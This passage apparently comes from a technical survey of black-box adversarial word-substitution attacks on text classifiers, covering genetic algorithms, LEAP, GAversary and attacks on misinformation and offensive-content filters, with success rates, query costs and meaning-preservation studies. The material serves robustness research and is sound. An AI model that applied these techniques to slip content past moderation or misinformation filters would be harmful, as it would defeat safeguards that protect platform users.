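On IMDB, the attacks that see only the predicted label did better than those that see scores, probably because they start with many words changed instead of adding changes gradually. The 2018 attack adds about one swap per generation and can use up its query budget before a long review changes label, whereas each random start changes dozens of words and uses one query. The short SNLI hypotheses need few swaps, so this advantage disappears, and both attacks with score access beat the hard-label genetic attack. Against Amazon's commercial sentiment analysis service, the hard-label genetic attack succeeded on 13 of 20 IMDB reviews within 2,000 queries, and TextHacker succeeded on 15.

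Other attacks change different parts of the procedure. *LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses estimated gradients and is unrelated to the particle swarm called LEAP. *LimeAttack* (2023) drops the random start and works from the original text, on the grounds that a poor starting text limits the rest of the search. LBA keeps one current text and proposes random swaps at the positions that the random start changed. It sometimes accepts a swap that looks worse, to escape dead ends.

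The table below lists modification rates on IMDB with BERT, in percent, as the later papers report them.

| Later attack | Texts kept | Query budget | Hard-label genetic attack | Later attack's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TextHoaxer* | one | 1,000 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| HQA-Attack | one | 1,000 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| TextHacker | four | 2,000 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| LBA | one | 1,000 | 18.8 | 3.7 |

The genetic attack comes last in every row, but its own rate varies more than threefold at the same budget. Guo and colleagues count the queries used for the random start, which leaves fewer for the search. That can't explain much, because in their tests the rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.8% when the budget rose from 700 to 1,000. In the original experiments, the restoring step alone brought the rate down to 6.0%. Guo and colleagues may have run a weaker version of the attack, which would explain part of LBA's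 lead.

Validity varied just as widely. In each of two studies, ten volunteers judged 50 of the genetic attack's IMDB texts. Their answers matched the original label 84.4% of the time in HQA-Attack's study and 64.4% in LBA's. The LBA study stopped the attack after 700 queries, when about a fifth of the words were still swapped. Because the attack starts with its worst text and then improves it, stopping early reduces validity but not the success rate.

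## A revised particle swarm: LEAP

*LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) presents the particle swarm attack as a way to test software. Each altered text is a test case, and any change from the label the program gave the original counts as a defect. The paper opens with the example of a military system that sorts incoming messages. When a few words in a report of heavy fighting are changed, the system files it under supplies.

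The LEAP paper criticizes the 2020 swarm of Zang and colleagues for settling too early and for being slow. All the swarm's particles have the same inertia, which falls on a fixed schedule, so late in the search they all gather around the best texts found so far, even if those are poor. In the paper's tests, the 2020 swarm took 178 seconds on average to produce one altered news item that fooled BERT.

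LEAP keeps the 60 particles, the 20 iterations and the two moves towards the best-known texts. It changes the starting velocities, the inertia, the number of words a move copies, and the mutation.

### Starting velocities from a Lévy flight

A Lévy flight is a random walk in which most steps are short and a few are very long. In Brownian motion, very long steps practically never occur. In a 500-step simulation by Xiao and colleagues, the Lévy steps ranged from −40 to 40 and the Brownian steps from −1 to 1.

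LEAP generates Lévy steps with the formula

s = μ / |ν|^(1/1.5),

where μ and ν are random numbers from bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 0.70 and 1. The long steps come from values of ν close to zero. If μ is 0.7, a ν of 1 gives a step of 0.7 and a ν of 0.01 gives a step of 15. About one draw in 125 is at least that close to zero.

LEAP sets the starting velocity to the larger of a Lévy step and an ordinary random number from the permitted range. This is meant to make the population more varied so that it explores more of the search space. But when each particle is a text, a high velocity only makes it more likely to copy words from the best texts found so far, and at the start each of those has just one changed word.

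TextAttack's reimplementation of LEAP swaps the Lévy step and the ordinary random number, using each where the paper uses the other. It also redraws any Lévy step outside the range from −3 to 3, which removes the long jumps.

### An inertia weight for each particle

In TextAttack's version, a particle whose fitness F is below the mean has the inertia

ω = ω_min + (ω_max − ω_min) × (F − F_min) / (F_mean − F_min),

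where ω_min is 0.2, ω_max is 0.8, and F_min and F_mean are the lowest and the mean fitness of the initial population. Every other particle gets a random inertia between 0.5 and 0.8, drawn from a Lévy distribution.

Suppose the lowest fitness is 0.10 and the mean is 0.20. A particle with fitness 0.12 then has an inertia ω of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.02/0.10 = 0.32, and one with fitness 0.19 has 0.74. The velocity formula multiplies the influence of the best texts by 1 − ω, which is 0.68 for the first particle and 0.26 for the second. The best texts therefore influence the weakest particles most, while particles near the mean keep more of their old velocity.

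The formula in Xiao and colleagues' paper contains F_max − F_min, the spread of the fitness values, which is probably a misprint for ω_max − ω_min. Against a confident victim model, all the fitness values may lie within 0.004 of each other, and the printed formula would then give every below-average particle an inertia of almost exactly 0.2.

The paper's algorithm also recalculates the lowest and mean fitness in every iteration, whereas TextAttack keeps the values from the initial population. As the search in TextAttack progresses, most particles rise above that initial mean and get a random inertia, so the adaptive part of the rule applies to fewer and fewer of them.

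### About one word per move

In the 2020 attack, each word's copying chance depends only on its own velocity, so one move can copy many words. LEAP instead applies the softmax function, which gives word d the copying chance

e^(v_d) / (e^(v_1) + e^(v_2) + … + e^(v_W)).

The chances add up to 1, so a move copies one word on average, however long the text is. According to TextAttack's documentation, this matches the authors' code and is intentional.

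Copying has no effect if both texts already have the same word at that position. This happens often because LEAP's paper repeats the doubtful sign in the 2020 velocity formula. Suppose one word in a 43-word news item differs from both best texts, the inertia is 0.5, V_max is 1 and the starting velocities are equal. In the first iteration, the printed formula gives a 0.3% chance of copying at that position. The opposite sign would give 15%, and TextAttack's larger velocities would raise this to 91%. If TextAttack still has the loop that a user questioned on GitHub, the move starts from the best text and inserts about one of the particle's own words, so the particle becomes nearly a copy of the best text.

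The softmax also cancels the effect of the Lévy starting velocity in TextAttack. The softmax depends only on the differences between velocities, and TextAttack gives every word in a particle the same starting velocity and inertia. Under the published update rule, the starting velocity adds the same amount to every word's velocity, so it can't affect any move. The paper's formula also seems to set one starting velocity per particle. If so, the authors' version has the same problem.

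### Greedy mutation

TextAttack's version of the 2020 swarm mutates a particle by picking at random from the best swaps at each position, whereas LEAP always makes the best swap in the whole text. Both rules need the same number of queries per mutation, so LEAP saves queries only if it succeeds in fewer iterations. LEAP also gives identical particles the same mutation, which reduces the variety that the Lévy start was meant to create.

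LEAP mutates a particle with a probability of 1 minus its modification rate, the share of words that differ from the original text. A text with a quarter of its words changed therefore mutates 75% of the time, compared with 50% in the 2020 attack. TextAttack's version of LEAP instead counts the words that differ from the particle's own best text, so a text that is its particle's best so far always mutates, however many of the original words have changed.

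### Success rates and times

Xiao and colleagues attacked BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and an LSTM. The texts were IMDB reviews, short news items on four topics from AG's News, and lines of poetry averaging eight words from Poem Sentiment. They used 1,000 texts per experiment and averaged the results over three runs. The only genetic attack in their comparison was Wang and colleagues' improved genetic algorithm. Each cell gives the success rate, then the modification rate, both in percent.

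| Dataset, victim model | LEAP | Swarm of 2020 | Improved genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 92.2 / 11.3 | 91.3 / 17.4 | 90.8 / 12.3 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 91.0 / 11.5 | 90.2 / 16.6 | 89.2 / 12.1 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 86.0 / 4.0 | 83.2 / 2.5 | 79.9 / 12.1 |
| AG's News, BERT | 81.2 / 15.7 | 69.6 / 24.4 | 70.5 / 17.9 |
| AG's News, DistilBERT | 67.2 / 16.2 | 64.4 / 24.8 | 62.1 / 16.8 |
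| AG's News, LSTM | 89.6 / 21.1 | 69.2 / 19.7 | 65.6 / 16.5 |
| Poem Sentiment, BERT | 71.4 / 16.1 | 65.8 / 19.6 | 57.6 / 17.9 |
| Poem Sentiment, DistilBERT | 68.1 / 15.7 | 64.0 / 20.1 | 58.8 / 20.0 |
| Poem Sentiment, LSTM | 65.1 / 13.3 | 59.5 / 16.5 | 49.9 / 14.3 |

LEAP had the highest success rate in all nine settings, averaging 79.1%, compared with 73.0% for the 2020 swarm and 69.4% for the genetic attack. But more than half of its average lead over the swarm comes from two settings, BERT and the LSTM on AG's News. On IMDB, the lead was never more than 2.8 points. The Poem Sentiment figures are based on few texts because the test set has only 104 lines. In at least one experiment, Xiao and colleagues sampled that set ten times to reach 1,000 texts.

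The 2020 swarm did worse against BERT on IMDB here than in its own paper, where it succeeded on 98.7% of reviews and changed 3.7% of the words. The longer reviews here may explain some of the difference.

LEAP took 29 seconds per successful attack against BERT on IMDB, compared with 59 for the 2020 swarm and 33 for the genetic attack. On AG's News, the times were 70, 178 and 205 seconds. All three attacks took longer there even though the news items are much shorter than the reviews, probably because the searches needed more iterations to succeed. Xiao and colleagues don't report query counts, but they infer from the shorter times that LEAP makes fewer queries.

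The attacks in the experiments drew their substitutes from different sources. LEAP takes synonyms from WordNet, the 2020 swarm uses HowNet's sememes, and the improved genetic algorithm uses embeddings. Xiao and colleagues prefer WordNet partly because they consider HowNet's search space too small, although Zang and colleagues had counted about three times as many substitutes per word in HowNet as in WordNet. The constraints differed too, at least if the experiments matched TextAttack's ready-made attacks. There, LEAP has a cap on the share of words it can change, but it may change the same word more than once. The 2020 swarm has no such cap, but it may change each word only once.

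Xiao and colleagues evaluated the altered texts using modification rates and perplexity rather than human readers, because these measures are easier to reproduce. In one example, BERT classified a report about the possible sale of a financial news website as science and technology. LEAP changed "Business Week" to "job Week" and "Web site" to "vane site", presumably because "web" and "vane" can both mean part of a feather. BERT then classified the report as business, the label many readers would have chosen for the original.

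Training on adversarial texts from LEAP made BERT harder to attack on IMDB. Xiao and colleagues used LEAP to attack a tenth of the training set, added the resulting texts to the training data and fine-tuned the model on the combined set. LEAP's success rate fell from 92.2% to 80.4%, and the genetic attack's fell from 90.8% to 77.6%. Training on texts from the genetic attack helped less, lowering LEAP's rate to 90.9% and the genetic attack's to 84.8%.

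### Which change matters

Xiao and colleagues also added three of the changes one at a time, with BERT as the victim model. Each cell gives the success rate (%), the modification rate (%) and the seconds per success.

| Version | IMDB | AG's News | Poem Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm of 2020 | 91.3 / 17.3 / 58.5 | 69.6 / 24.4 / 177.8 | 65.8 / 19.6 / 1.5 |
| With Lévy start | 91.6 / 13.5 / 44.0 | 71.2 / 17.8 / 123.0 | 69.0 / 18.9 / 1.9 |
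| With adaptive inertia as well | 91.6 / 11.8 / 34.8 | 77.8 / 15.8 / 99.7 | 71.1 / 16.9 / 1.8 |
| Full LEAP, with greedy mutation | 92.2 / 11.3 / 29.4 | 81.2 / 15.7 / 70.2 | 71.4 / 16.1 / 1.4 |

Adaptive inertia raised success on AG's News the most, by 6.6 points, and greedy mutation added another 3.4. On IMDB, none of the changes raised success by more than 0.6 points. The paper's text contradicts its table in places. It attributes an 11.6-point gain on AG's News to the Lévy start and adaptive inertia, but that is the gain from the full attack. It also says greedy mutation lowered success on Poem Sentiment by 0.3 points, while the table shows a 0.3-point rise.

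In the second row, the time on AG's News fell by almost a third and the modification rate by more than six points, but the Lévy start can't have caused this if the softmax cancels the starting velocities. The paper doesn't specify which step introduced the softmax or which switched the substitutes from HowNet to WordNet. If both changes were made in the second row, they could explain the improvement.

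### The same substitutes for both swarms

In August 2026, TextAttack published a benchmark that gave LEAP and the 2020 swarm search the same WordNet substitutes, constraints and settings. The victim model was a CNN trained on AG's News.

| | LEAP, no query limit | 2020 search, no query limit | LEAP, 2,000 queries | 2020 search, 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts attacked | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
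| Success rate | 95% | 95% | 24% | 23% |
| Average queries | 44,072 | 46,753 | 1,541 | 1,560 |
| Modification rate | 9.3% | 9.9% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Running time | 157 s | 354 s | 43 s | 47 s |

LEAP succeeded on one more text out of 100 with the query limit and had no advantage without it. The large gains on AG's News in the original paper may therefore come more from the substitutes and constraints than from the search. The benchmark isn't enough to confirm this, because it used a different victim model, few texts and a reimplementation that departs from the paper. Its developers also call the result directional, not definitive.

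Without a query limit, LEAP took less than half the time but used only 6% fewer queries. A shorter running time is therefore poor evidence of fewer queries, although Xiao and colleagues treated it as evidence.

A later paper with the same first author, *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing* (2024), proposes an adaptive beam search instead of a swarm. The paper tests software built on large language models and reports that existing testing methods had limited effect on it.

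### Associations instead of synonyms

Huang and Chen (2024), in *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems*, keep a discrete swarm but use chains of associated words instead of synonyms. Their attack on Chinese classifiers can turn the Chinese word for "naive" into the English word, and then into Chinese characters that sound like "naive" but mean "take clothes". Other links use a word's romanised spelling, its initials or characters that look alike. The fitness is (1 − C)/L, where C is the probability of the correct label and L is the total number of links used. This rewards short chains, but it can rank a failure above a success. On a two-label task, a text with one link and a C of 0.6 scores 0.40 although the model still labels it correctly, while a text with three links and a C of 0.1 scores 0.30 although the model mislabels it. The attack reduced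 the accuracy of Baidu's commercial filter on offensive texts from 96.4% to 25.2%, while two other Chinese attacks reduced it to 32.6% and 37.8%. Huang and Chen did not test another search method with the same associations, so we don't know how much the swarm contributed to this result.

A swarm can work with very different substitutes because it needs only a list of permitted replacements and a score for ranking texts. In Huang and Chen's attack, the search is partly tied to the substitutes, because the fitness score includes the length of the chains and some of the swarm's moves follow links between associated words. The benefit of a better search also depends on the substitutes. In the early draft by Zang and colleagues, the swarm's lead over the genetic algorithm shrank when both used sememes.

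## GAversary and other redesigned genetic attacks

While LEAP revised the particle swarm, other researchers redesigned the genetic attack. The newest version is GAversary, which Singh, Brownlee and Elawady introduced in June 2026 in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. It needs access to the classifier's scores, and its mutation is meant to pick substitutes that fit the surrounding words.

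### Storing only the changes

GAversary stores an altered text as a list of pairs, each with a position and a replacement word. If the original is "green grapes are very tasty", the list (2, apples), (4, highly) stands for "green apples are highly tasty". An empty list stands for the original.

In crossover, each replacement from either parent has a 50% chance of passing to the child. If both parents have changed the same position, the child gets one of the two replacements. This is equivalent to the uniform crossover of 2018, so the list saves memory but doesn't change the search.

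The 2018 attack creates its first population by changing one word in each copy of the text, while GAversary applies its mutation five times to each copy. Mutations can hit the same position more than once, so a copy starts with up to five changed words. If ten words of a 20-word film snippet are eligible, five random draws reach about four different positions, so about a fifth of the words are changed when the search starts.

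The fitness is the gap between the victim model's scores for the correct and wrong labels, which the search tries to close. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, the gap is 0.6. Singh and colleagues define it only for two labels, although one of their datasets has four. They select parents with TextAttack's softmax rule at a temperature of 0.3. If that rule uses the wrong label's probability, a text at 0.4 becomes a parent 1.9 times as often as one at 0.2. The children then replace the whole population. The 2018 attack keeps the best text, but Singh and colleagues don't mention doing so.

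To mutate a text, GAversary picks a random word, skipping stop words such as "the" and "to". It estimates a GloVe vector for that position from up to four words on either side and takes the words with the nearest vectors as candidates. It then replaces the word with the candidate that moves the victim model's prediction furthest towards the wrong label.

The paper doesn't explain how to estimate a vector for a gap. GloVe has one fixed vector per word and can't by itself predict a missing word. The substitutes in the published examples look more like neighbours of the original word than predictions from context. In "some of the figures from the real-life story", GAversary changed "figures" to "numerals". Nothing in the surrounding words suggests numbers, but "figures" can mean numerals. In another example, it changed "the" to "per", although the mutation should have skipped "the". The program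 may therefore differ from the description, and the context may have had little influence on the results.

### Results on film snippets and news

Singh and colleagues attacked three classifiers supplied with TextAttack: WordCNN, WordLSTM and BERT. The texts were film review snippets from MR, averaging 20 words, and news items from AG's News, averaging 43. They compared GAversary with BAE and A2T, two attacks that don't use a population. BAE uses BERT to predict words that fit a gap in the text. A2T ranks words by gradients and replaces them with neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings.

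The cells for the three attacks list the accuracy after the attack (%), the modification rate (%) and the average number of queries, in that order.

| Dataset, victim model | Accuracy before | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, WordCNN | 76.8 | 27.6 / 12.9 / 59 | 44.3 / 13.7 / 16 | 5.8 / 21.4 / 92 |
| MR, WordLSTM | 77.9 | 25.0 / 11.8 / 57 | 38.6 / 11.4 / 14 | 7.0 / 20.4 / 89 |
| MR, BERT | 84.2 | 36.5 / 13.7 / 63 | 59.8 / 12.0 / 18 | 19.5 / 20.7 / 133 |
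| AG's News, WordCNN | 91.6 | 73.9 / 6.7 / 114 | 82.2 / 8.5 / 27 | 56.9 / 13.1 / 204 |
| AG's News, WordLSTM | 91.6 | 73.5 / 6.7 / 116 | 77.5 / 7.6 / 25 | 62.1 / 12.7 / 205 |
| AG's News, BERT | 95.1 | 81.6 / 7.3 / 123 | 82.9 / 7.7 / 27 | 73.2 / 12.3 / 218 |

GAversary reduced accuracy more than the other attacks in all six settings. On MR, the classifiers' accuracies under attack imply success rates of 92% against WordCNN and 77% against BERT, compared with 64% and 57% for BAE. On AG's News, GAversary succeeded on 38% of the texts that WordCNN had labelled correctly and 23% of those that BERT had. A news item usually contains many words that indicate its topic, so changing five or six of them may leave enough for the classifier to identify it.

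### What the comparison leaves out

GAversary changed almost twice as many words as rival attacks. It has no constraints on part of speech or similarity, while BAE takes grammar and context into account, so the results don't separate the effect of the search from the effect of a larger search space. Yoo and colleagues designed their benchmark to avoid this problem.

Singh and colleagues did not test any earlier genetic or swarm attack, although TextAttack includes several. According to Morris and colleagues, the ready-made version of the 2018 attack may change at most 20% of the words. On MR, GAversary changed more than 20% on average in all three settings, so many of its successes would have counted as failures under that limit.

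The mutation step in the 2018 genetic attack already used both the victim model's probabilities and the words around a replacement, although the GAversary paper argues that earlier genetic attacks lacked one or the other. GAversary's new elements are its method of finding candidate replacements and its start with five changes, and the paper doesn't test either separately.

A2T is also an odd choice for a black-box comparison, because it uses gradients, which require access to the model's internals. It comes from a paper on adversarial training, where using little compute matters more than a high success rate.

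The low success rate on AG's News is probably due to the limits of the search as well as the strength of the classifiers. In TextAttack's benchmark, both swarm searches succeeded on nearly all of a small sample of news items, though they had no query limit and used different constraints.

### Fewer queries than the algorithm needs

The paper's text gives a population of 60 and reports no improvement after 20 generations, but its settings table lists a population of 20 and a maximum of 30 generations. The numbers in the text are TextAttack's defaults for the 2018 attack.

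Neither set fits the reported query counts, which average 92 for WordCNN and 89 for WordLSTM on MR. The first population takes 5 × 20 = 100 mutations with 20 members and 300 with 60, and each mutation should submit its candidates to the victim model. Even with 20 members and one candidate per mutation, the attack would take 100 queries before the first crossover. With eight candidates per mutation, it would take 800.

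Caching the model's answers for reuse would save some queries, because all members start from the same text and their first mutations often repeat each other. After two or three random swaps, most members differ and the savings become small. Singh and colleagues mention response caching as future work.

Early stopping could explain the counts if the program checks every submitted text and stops at the first success. With eight candidates per mutation, 92 queries would cover about 11 mutations. The attack would then typically succeed on the second or third member of the first population, before any crossover. The modification rate is consistent with this, since 21% of a 20-word snippet is about four words, which is how many five mutations change on average. In that case, the genetic algorithm would contribute little to GAversary's results on MR. However, the paper also lists early stopping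 as future work.

Or perhaps the program's mutation doesn't query the victim model. As future work, Singh and colleagues propose testing each candidate on the model before choosing one, which the mutation supposedly does already. Without those tests, 92 queries would be enough for a first population of 20 and three or four further generations. This explanation fits the modification rate less well, because each generation tends to add changes.

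On AG's News, about 77% of the attacks on BERT failed, and a failed attack that runs for 30 generations evaluates at least 600 texts. If every failed attack ran that long, the average over all attacks would exceed 460 queries, but the paper reports 218. Either the reported average covers only successful attacks, or failed ones also stop early.

GAversary's speed relative to other attacks depends on the classifier it targets. On a subset of MR, GAversary took 66 seconds against WordCNN, while A2T took 117 and BAE 666. BAE has to run BERT to find its candidates, which probably accounts for much of its time. Against BERT, GAversary took 1,547 seconds, BAE 1,484 and A2T 400. The abstract's claim of a roughly 5% longer running time therefore applies only to the comparison with BAE on BERT.

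### Ranking texts by several objectives

GAversary's fitness doesn't depend on how many words have changed, and Singh and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for each replacement. That would require a decision about how much closer to the wrong label one changed word has to bring the text. An earlier attack avoids the decision by keeping the objectives separate. In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020) give every altered text three scores:

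- f1 is the absolute change in the victim model's output.
- f2 measures how many words are the same at the same position. For a text of n words with k changed, it equals (n − k)/(n + k), so two changes in 20 words give 18/22 = 0.82.
- f3 is the similarity between the two texts' sentence vectors, which come from a network called InferSent.

The attack ranks texts with NSGA-2, a standard method for optimizing several objectives at once. One text dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Texts that no other text dominates form the first group. NSGA-2 then removes them and forms the next group in the same way. The following scores are invented.

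| Text | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| E | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

B dominates C because it is better on all three scores. A, B, D and E do not dominate one another, since a larger effect on the model always comes with lower similarity. These four therefore form the first group, and C comes after them.

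If the next generation has room for only three texts, NSGA-2 has to drop one of the first group. It keeps A and D, which have the highest and lowest scores. For B and E, it adds up the distances between each text's neighbours on each objective, as shares of the full range. B gets 0.63 + 0.33 + 0.42 = 1.38 and E gets 0.42 + 0.73 + 0.67 = 1.82, so E is in a less crowded part of the group and stays. This keeps a range of compromises in the population, from slight changes with little effect to heavy changes with a large effect.

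The unaltered text can survive to the end without fooling the model, because it has the highest possible f2 and f3 and so nothing can dominate it. Because f1 uses an absolute value, it also rewards a rise in the correct label's score as much as an equal fall. If the victim model gives the correct label a score of 0.70, an altered text at 0.45 fools it and one at 0.95 makes it more confident, but both have an f1 of 0.25.

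After at most 60 generations, the attack picks the text with the highest value of f2 × f3 / L^1.2, where L measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. This score doesn't include the victim model's output, so it works only if the attack has already removed texts that don't fool the victim model.

In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) also treat the attack as a problem with several objectives, arguing that previous studies often neglected how noticeable the changes are.

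### A mutation that copies imperfectly

Mathai and colleagues first use InferSent to choose which words to replace, a step that requires no queries. A substitute must have a cosine similarity above 0.6 to the original word in both the ordinary and the counter-fitted GloVe vectors. The attack generates every possible combination of the substitutes and draws its first population from them. The population size is 64.

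The attack mutates a sentence with a sequence-to-sequence network, which takes one sentence as input and outputs another. The network was trained to reproduce its input. Its most probable output is usually an exact copy, while the next four each differ in one or two words. The attack picks one of the five at random. Because the network processes the whole sentence, it can produce words that suit the context. But its training data included the test sets, which contain the texts that the attack alters.

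The attack can also add typing errors to half the population by swapping neighbouring letters or hitting an adjacent key. The table gives success rates in percent. DeepWordBug, the comparison attack, changes individual characters.

| Dataset, victim model | Words only, GloVe mutation | Words only, network mutation | Network mutation and typing errors | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, character LSTM | 52.6 | 63.7 | 73.7 | 42.3 |
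| SST-2, word LSTM | 37.1 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 52.2 |
| SST-2, ELMo LSTM | 28.2 | 39.8 | 59.8 | 37.3 |
| IMDB, character LSTM | 30.1 | 34.8 | 39.5 | 14.7 |
| IMDB, word LSTM | 19.7 | 23.6 | 42.7 | 24.9 |
| IMDB, ELMo LSTM | 17.3 | 22.7 | 27.2 | 14.7 |

The ELMo model combines whole words and characters. The abstract's averages of 65.67% on SST-2 and 36.45% on IMDB include typing errors. With word changes alone, the averages were about 50% and 27%, and the attack did slightly worse than DeepWordBug against the word LSTM on both datasets. The network mutation beat the GloVe mutation by 4 to 12 points in every row. This comparison is better evidence for context-aware mutation than GAversary provides, because the rest of the attack stayed the same.

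The absolute success rates are less certain. In every row, the accuracy that Mathai and colleagues report after the attack equals 100% minus the success rate. If they attacked every test text, the success rates include texts that the classifier already mislabelled before the attack. The character LSTM mislabelled 13% of IMDB reviews without any attack, which would account for most of DeepWordBug's 14.7% success rate.

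The network is also slow. One generation took three seconds on the graphics card they used, compared with half a second for the GloVe mutation, so 60 generations would take three minutes per text.

### Choosing the positions first

Shijun Ye and three colleagues described a different genetic attack in a two-page 2021 paper, *Heuristic-word-selection genetic algorithm for generating natural language adversarial examples*. According to Singh and colleagues, the attack first removes each word in turn and measures the effect on the victim model. It then selects the most influential words and replaces all of them before the genetic algorithm starts, so the search only decides which synonyms to use.

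The synonyms come from the ten nearest GloVe neighbours within a distance of 0.5, with frequent words first, and must have the same part of speech as the original word. The fitness function includes cosine similarity to the original text. The crossover is the same as GAversary's.

Fixing the positions makes the search space much smaller. If a text has 12 replaceable words with ten synonyms each, an attack that may change any number of them has 11^12 − 1, or about 3.1 trillion, possible altered texts, while one that must change five particular words has 10^5, or 100,000. Finding the influential words takes just one query per word.

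However, the search can't correct a poor selection of words. A word that matters little on its own may matter a great deal after another swap, but Ye's attack never tries replacing it. The attack also can't restore a selected word that turns out not to matter, whereas crossover in GAversary can drop such changes. The benchmark by Yoo and colleagues showed, on MR with HowNet substitutes, how much a fixed ranking of words can hurt an attack. Singh and colleagues give no success rates for Ye's attack, so how it compares with GAversary is unclear.

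Zhou, Li and Min (2022) propose a less rigid design in *Attention-Based Genetic Algorithm for Adversarial Attack in Natural Language Processing*. Their attack uses an attention mechanism to estimate which words matter and directs both crossover and mutation towards them.

### Larger classifiers

The most capable victim model in GAversary's tests is BERT, which dates from 2018. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduces BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation filters. A later version of the paper includes larger victim models, classifiers built on Google's Gemma language models with two and seven billion parameters. The attacks include the 2018 genetic attack and the sememe-and-swarm attack, both from the OpenAttack library.

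The table gives the percentage of texts whose predicted label each attack changed, with the genetic attack first and the swarm second. The approximate Gemma figures are derived from the paper's averages over all four classifiers.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma, mean of both sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided news articles | 94 / 42 | 86 / 34 | 72 / 42 |
| Propaganda in single sentences | 88 / 76 | 84 / 68 | 82 / 64 |
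| Fact-checking | 90 / 76 | 79 / 64 | 70 / 60 |
| Rumours in Twitter threads | 71 / 31 | 46 / 21 | 48 / 26 |

The Gemma classifiers were usually harder to attack than the BiLSTM but not consistently harder than BERT. These shares also count attacks that turned a wrong answer into a right one, so they are not quite success rates. In a stricter test, the attacks had to make the classifier accept one-sided articles that it had correctly flagged. The genetic attack succeeded on 71% of these articles against BERT and 93% against the smaller Gemma model, while the particle-swarm attack succeeded on 12% and 66%, respectively.

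The genetic attack beat the swarm on all of BODEGA's tasks, contrary to what Zang and colleagues found, but it made far more queries. It averaged 887 queries per text on single sentences, compared with 100 for the swarm, and 2,605 on Twitter threads, compared with 330. In the experiments by Yoo and colleagues, the swarm usually made more queries than the genetic search. Differences between the libraries' implementations probably explain much of this reversal. BODEGA uses each attack's default settings, and OpenAttack gives the genetic attack a population of 20 instead of 60.

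BODEGA sets no query limit, which suits population searches. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) estimate that social networks let a user submit 10 to 100 posts a day. They repeat the test with a limit of 50 queries and leave out the genetic and swarm attacks. At 50 posts a day, submitting the genetic attack's average number of queries for a single sentence would take almost 18 days. Submitting GAversary's reported average on MR would take two or three days.

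Two papers use genetic word substitution for other purposes. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) measures how uncertain a language model is about a question by evolving reworded versions of it. It creates the first population by replacing a keyword with a synonym or with a broader or narrower term from WordNet, or by deleting the keyword. Crossover then cuts sentences into segments and joins them at random. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) adapts the 2018 attack to test whether explanations of a model's predictions remain stable when words change. Because of limited computing power, it uses a population of only 10 texts and at most 10 generations, but the search still takes about 250% longer per text than greedy search.

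## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

A wrong answer counts against a classifier only if the attack left the text's correct label unchanged. In the reader studies by Alzantot et al. and Zang et al., most altered texts kept their correct label, though fewer did on SST-2 than on IMDB. Later studies used more readers, and some also had readers judge whether the meaning had survived, which is a harder test to pass.

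### Asking about meaning instead of the label

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested whether meaning survived the 2018 genetic attack and TextFooler, which also uses counter-fitted embeddings. The genetic attack had altered IMDB reviews to fool an LSTM, and TextFooler had altered texts from IMDB, Yelp and MR to fool BERT. For each attack and dataset, the researchers took 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier and collected ten answers per text on Mechanical Turk. Workers saw the original and altered versions side by side and rated whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

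The genetic attack's texts averaged 2.70 and TextFooler's 3.28, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed. They suspect that TextFooler did better because it also filters texts by sentence similarity, though the two attacks also faced different victim models. The workers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

Morris and colleagues argue that earlier studies got more favorable results because they asked how "similar" two texts were, and people call texts similar if most of the words match. This criticism applies to the 2018 similarity ratings but not to the labels the same volunteers gave.

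A substitution that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. This can happen, for example, when a classifier has to tell modern English from Shakespeare's and an attack replaces "why" with "wherefore".

LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 32% of the genetic attack's texts and 50% of TextFooler's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick". Cases of this error rose from 20 to 294 across 3,115 altered texts from the two attacks. The true shares are probably higher, because LanguageTool misses many errors. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, and the checker reported only 0.97 errors per text.

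### How many substitutes are synonyms

Chiang and Lee looked for the cause of changes in meaning in the sets of substitute words. They tested WordNet, counter-fitted embeddings and two methods that take substitutes from BERT, but not HowNet. They used WordNet as the standard instead of human judges, and a program decided which sense each word had in a text.

PWWS, which draws on WordNet, replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 news items. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the original word in the sense used in the text, while 75.4% matched a different sense of the word. In one item, "around the world" became "around the cosmos".

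For each word that TextFooler had changed, Chiang and Lee examined the 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense, and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. None were antonyms, which counter-fitting is meant to push away. The remaining 27.22 had none of these relations to the original word in WordNet. Substituting such words can badly change the meaning, as when TextFooler turned a "manned rocket" into a "desolate bomb" in a report on a space contest.

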